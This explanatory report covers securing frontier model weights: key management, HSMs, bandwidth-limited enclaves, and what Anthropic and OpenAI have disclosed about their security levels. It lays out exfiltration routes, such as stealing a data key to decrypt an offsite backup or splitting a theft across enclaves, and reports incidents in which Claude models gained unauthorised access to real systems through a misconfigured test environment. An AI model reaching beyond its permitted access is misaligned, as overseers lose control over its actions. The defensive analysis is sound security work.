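The argument for starting with encryption and key management is that one wrapping key can protect hundreds of files, including forgotten backups. HSMs and key management services are also available now, and engineers can introduce them without changing how researchers work.

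Encryption doesn't restrain anyone who has permission to decrypt, so there is a case for reducing the number of copies and readers. Most of the intruders and insiders in the breach reports had valid access of some kind. Every extra server with plaintext weights also gives an attacker another chance. If each server had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being breached in a year, a developer with 1,000 servers would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach. With 100 servers, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Real servers usually run the same software, so a single flaw can expose all of them, which makes the benefit of having fewer hard to calculate.

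NSA and RAND disagree partly because they wrote for different readers. NSA advised organisations that install a finished model from someone else and may hold only a few copies of it. RAND advised the companies that train leading models, where many researchers use many checkpoints.

For a company of that kind, the best starting point is probably a list of every copy of the weights and everyone who can read it. The developer needs this list to write a key policy that restricts each key to the programs that need it. It can move the wrapping keys into an HSM at the same time. The main mistake would be to buy the HSM, keep everyone's existing permissions and consider the weights secure.

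*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more ambitious solution, a tamper-resistant hardware module that holds the weights themselves. It argues that such modules would greatly reduce the number of ways to attack a model and could be used where confidential computing isn't secure enough, such as in sensitive national security work. They might also support international agreements by letting countries check promises about where a model runs. The module would combine key custody and copy control, but the agenda presents it as something to develop, so it doesn't settle what a developer should do first today.

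### What a bandwidth limit can stop

The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft rely on the weights being too large to copy out quickly. A hardware device limits how much data can leave the enclave each second, even if an intruder controls every server inside and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues do not set an exact limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants to delay a theft.

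Transferring a two-terabyte checkpoint (16 trillion bits) out at one megabit per second takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens at higher speeds.

| Outbound limit | Two-terabyte checkpoint | The same model compressed to 500 GB | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 0.026 milliseconds |
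| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 0.0026 milliseconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 0.00026 milliseconds |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection. If normal traffic takes up 90 per cent of a one-megabit limit, the theft takes about five years. But a thief who controls ten enclaves can send a tenth of the model from each and finish in 18.5 days. Bandwidth limits therefore work better when the developer keeps fewer copies of the model.

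A limit this low is practical for research inside a company but not for a large public service. At four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 600 people who each receive 50 tokens per second. A service that sends text to 100,000 people at that rate needs 160 megabits per second, and an attacker could copy the checkpoint out through that connection in about 28 hours. The SL5 draft is meant mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, and such a company can accept a much lower limit.

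Developers can also reduce the amount of data that needs to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and running programs that need a lot of data inside the enclave. They also suggest monitoring traffic, since a 185-day delay helps only if someone detects the theft in that time.

The limit has to be in hardware because people misconfigure software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. As far as the company's account shows, the models didn't take any weights, but a similar mistake could undo a limit set only in software.

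Bandwidth limits do little to protect small files. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task, might take up 200 MB, and an attacker could extract it in 27 minutes at one megabit per second. A page of sensitive training data would take a fraction of a second. The SL5 draft assumes that the model is much larger than anything that legitimately leaves the enclave, and it calls for other controls where that isn't true.

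No useful limit on an enclave's outbound bandwidth can stop an intruder from sending out a key, because a 256-bit key crosses a one-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. This matters if the developer has an encrypted copy of the checkpoint elsewhere, such as a backup in another region. An intruder inside the enclave could copy the data key from a server's memory and send it to an accomplice with access to the backup, who could then download the backup over a fast connection outside the enclave and decrypt it.

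The developer can prevent this by encrypting the backup under a separate data key, which the HSM unwraps only for a restore that two people have approved. The intruder's stolen key then opens only the copy inside the enclave, where the bandwidth limit still applies. The encrypted disks that carry weights between enclaves need the same precaution. A two-terabyte disk fits in a pocket, so its key should reach the destination separately and open only that disk.

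### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic's public report on the measures it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) lists outbound bandwidth controls, two-party authorisation, rules for approving changes and control over the software on employees' computers. ASL-3 is the company's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic said these measures protect weights against attackers other than states, and admitted that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

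Anthropic's later risk reports also cover the subject. The table of contents for the Claude Opus 4.6 report lists a section on weight security that includes notable controls. Another Anthropic report lists both weight security and classifiers that block dangerous answers among Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons. Weight security is needed alongside the classifiers because someone who steals the weights can run them on other computers without the classifiers.

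Such reports can disclose only the failures a company knows about. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's report disclosed an 11-month gap in one of its classifiers, which the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. But a company can also honestly describe a protection without knowing that it isn't fully working, and this could happen with a key policy or a bandwidth limit too.

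Some of the information about OpenAI comes from unnamed sources. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, says that OpenAI keeps much of its proprietary technology on systems without an internet connection. To protect its weights, the company blocks internet connections unless they are specifically approved. It also controls entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans and tells fewer employees about new algorithms. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office.

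The table lists these measures alongside OpenAI's earlier proposal for encrypting weights. The last column gives a question that would help an outsider judge each one.

| Company | Measure | Who says so | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outbound bandwidth controls | The company | What is the limit, and are any encrypted copies outside it? |
| Anthropic | Two-party authorisation | The company | Does it cover the use of keys as well as changes to permissions? |
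| OpenAI | Encryption of weights until they reach the GPU | The company, as a goal in 2024 | Which production systems now work this way? |
| OpenAI | Internet connections blocked by default | Unnamed sources, through the Financial Times | How fast are the approved connections? |
| OpenAI | Offline systems for much of its technology | Unnamed sources, through the Financial Times | Do these systems hold every copy of the weights? |

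None of these statements mentions an HSM, so they don't show where either company keeps its wrapping keys. Both may well use HSMs, since the large cloud key services use them to protect customers' keys.

Blocking connections by default stops a program from contacting an unknown server, but it does not limit connection speed. An attacker who takes over an approved connection can still send data through it at full speed.

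Developers could give more useful information without revealing their keys or network plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers, and eventually for states too. It gives the company 0 per cent for measurable containment thresholds because "extremely difficult" is not testable.

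A developer could make a measurable promise, such as that an intruder who controls every server in an enclave can't remove more than 1 per cent of a two-terabyte model in 30 days. The developer would then need an outbound limit of about 62 kilobits per second, or a higher limit with a reliable way to stop large transfers early. An outside tester could check this by trying to send dummy data through the boundary. The developer could make a similar promise about keys, such as that no single employee can obtain the data key for an unreleased model.

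### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters couldn't verify the estimate, and neither company immediately replied to it.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who served on the National Security Council and has studied the companies' security practices, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen considered this far too low to stop a state such as China. The article also cites Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that AI companies could do much more and should be required to.

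Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. In its August risk report, the company had already acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against states using advanced methods. It didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection. Gupta's account includes no reply from OpenAI.

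The estimate is plausible because it fits Anthropic's admission and Thiergart's view in 2025 that leading laboratories were moving from SL2 to SL3. But the assessments behind it are not public, and a company can be "just below" SL3 for many reasons. It might have excellent key custody and poor checks on staff, or the reverse. Companies and outside reviewers could now publish results against a common list, RAND's 262 controls.

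Gupta also writes that US officials had disclosed that the two companies developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. This claim goes further than the official statements of 2 December, so the Financial Times report is not evidence that anyone can decrypt stored weights. It does suggest another reason to protect them, because a thief could use a stolen model to look for weaknesses in other people's encryption.

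SL3 looks achievable soon. If both companies began work when RAND published its controls in August 2026 and kept to RAND's estimate, they would finish between February and August 2027. Protection against the most capable states would take longer and cost more. Rosen said it would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

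Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the country could protect its most important models at SL5 if it decided to. Government help could be especially valuable for vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough to find a foreign agent, who might have permission to approve the use of a key.
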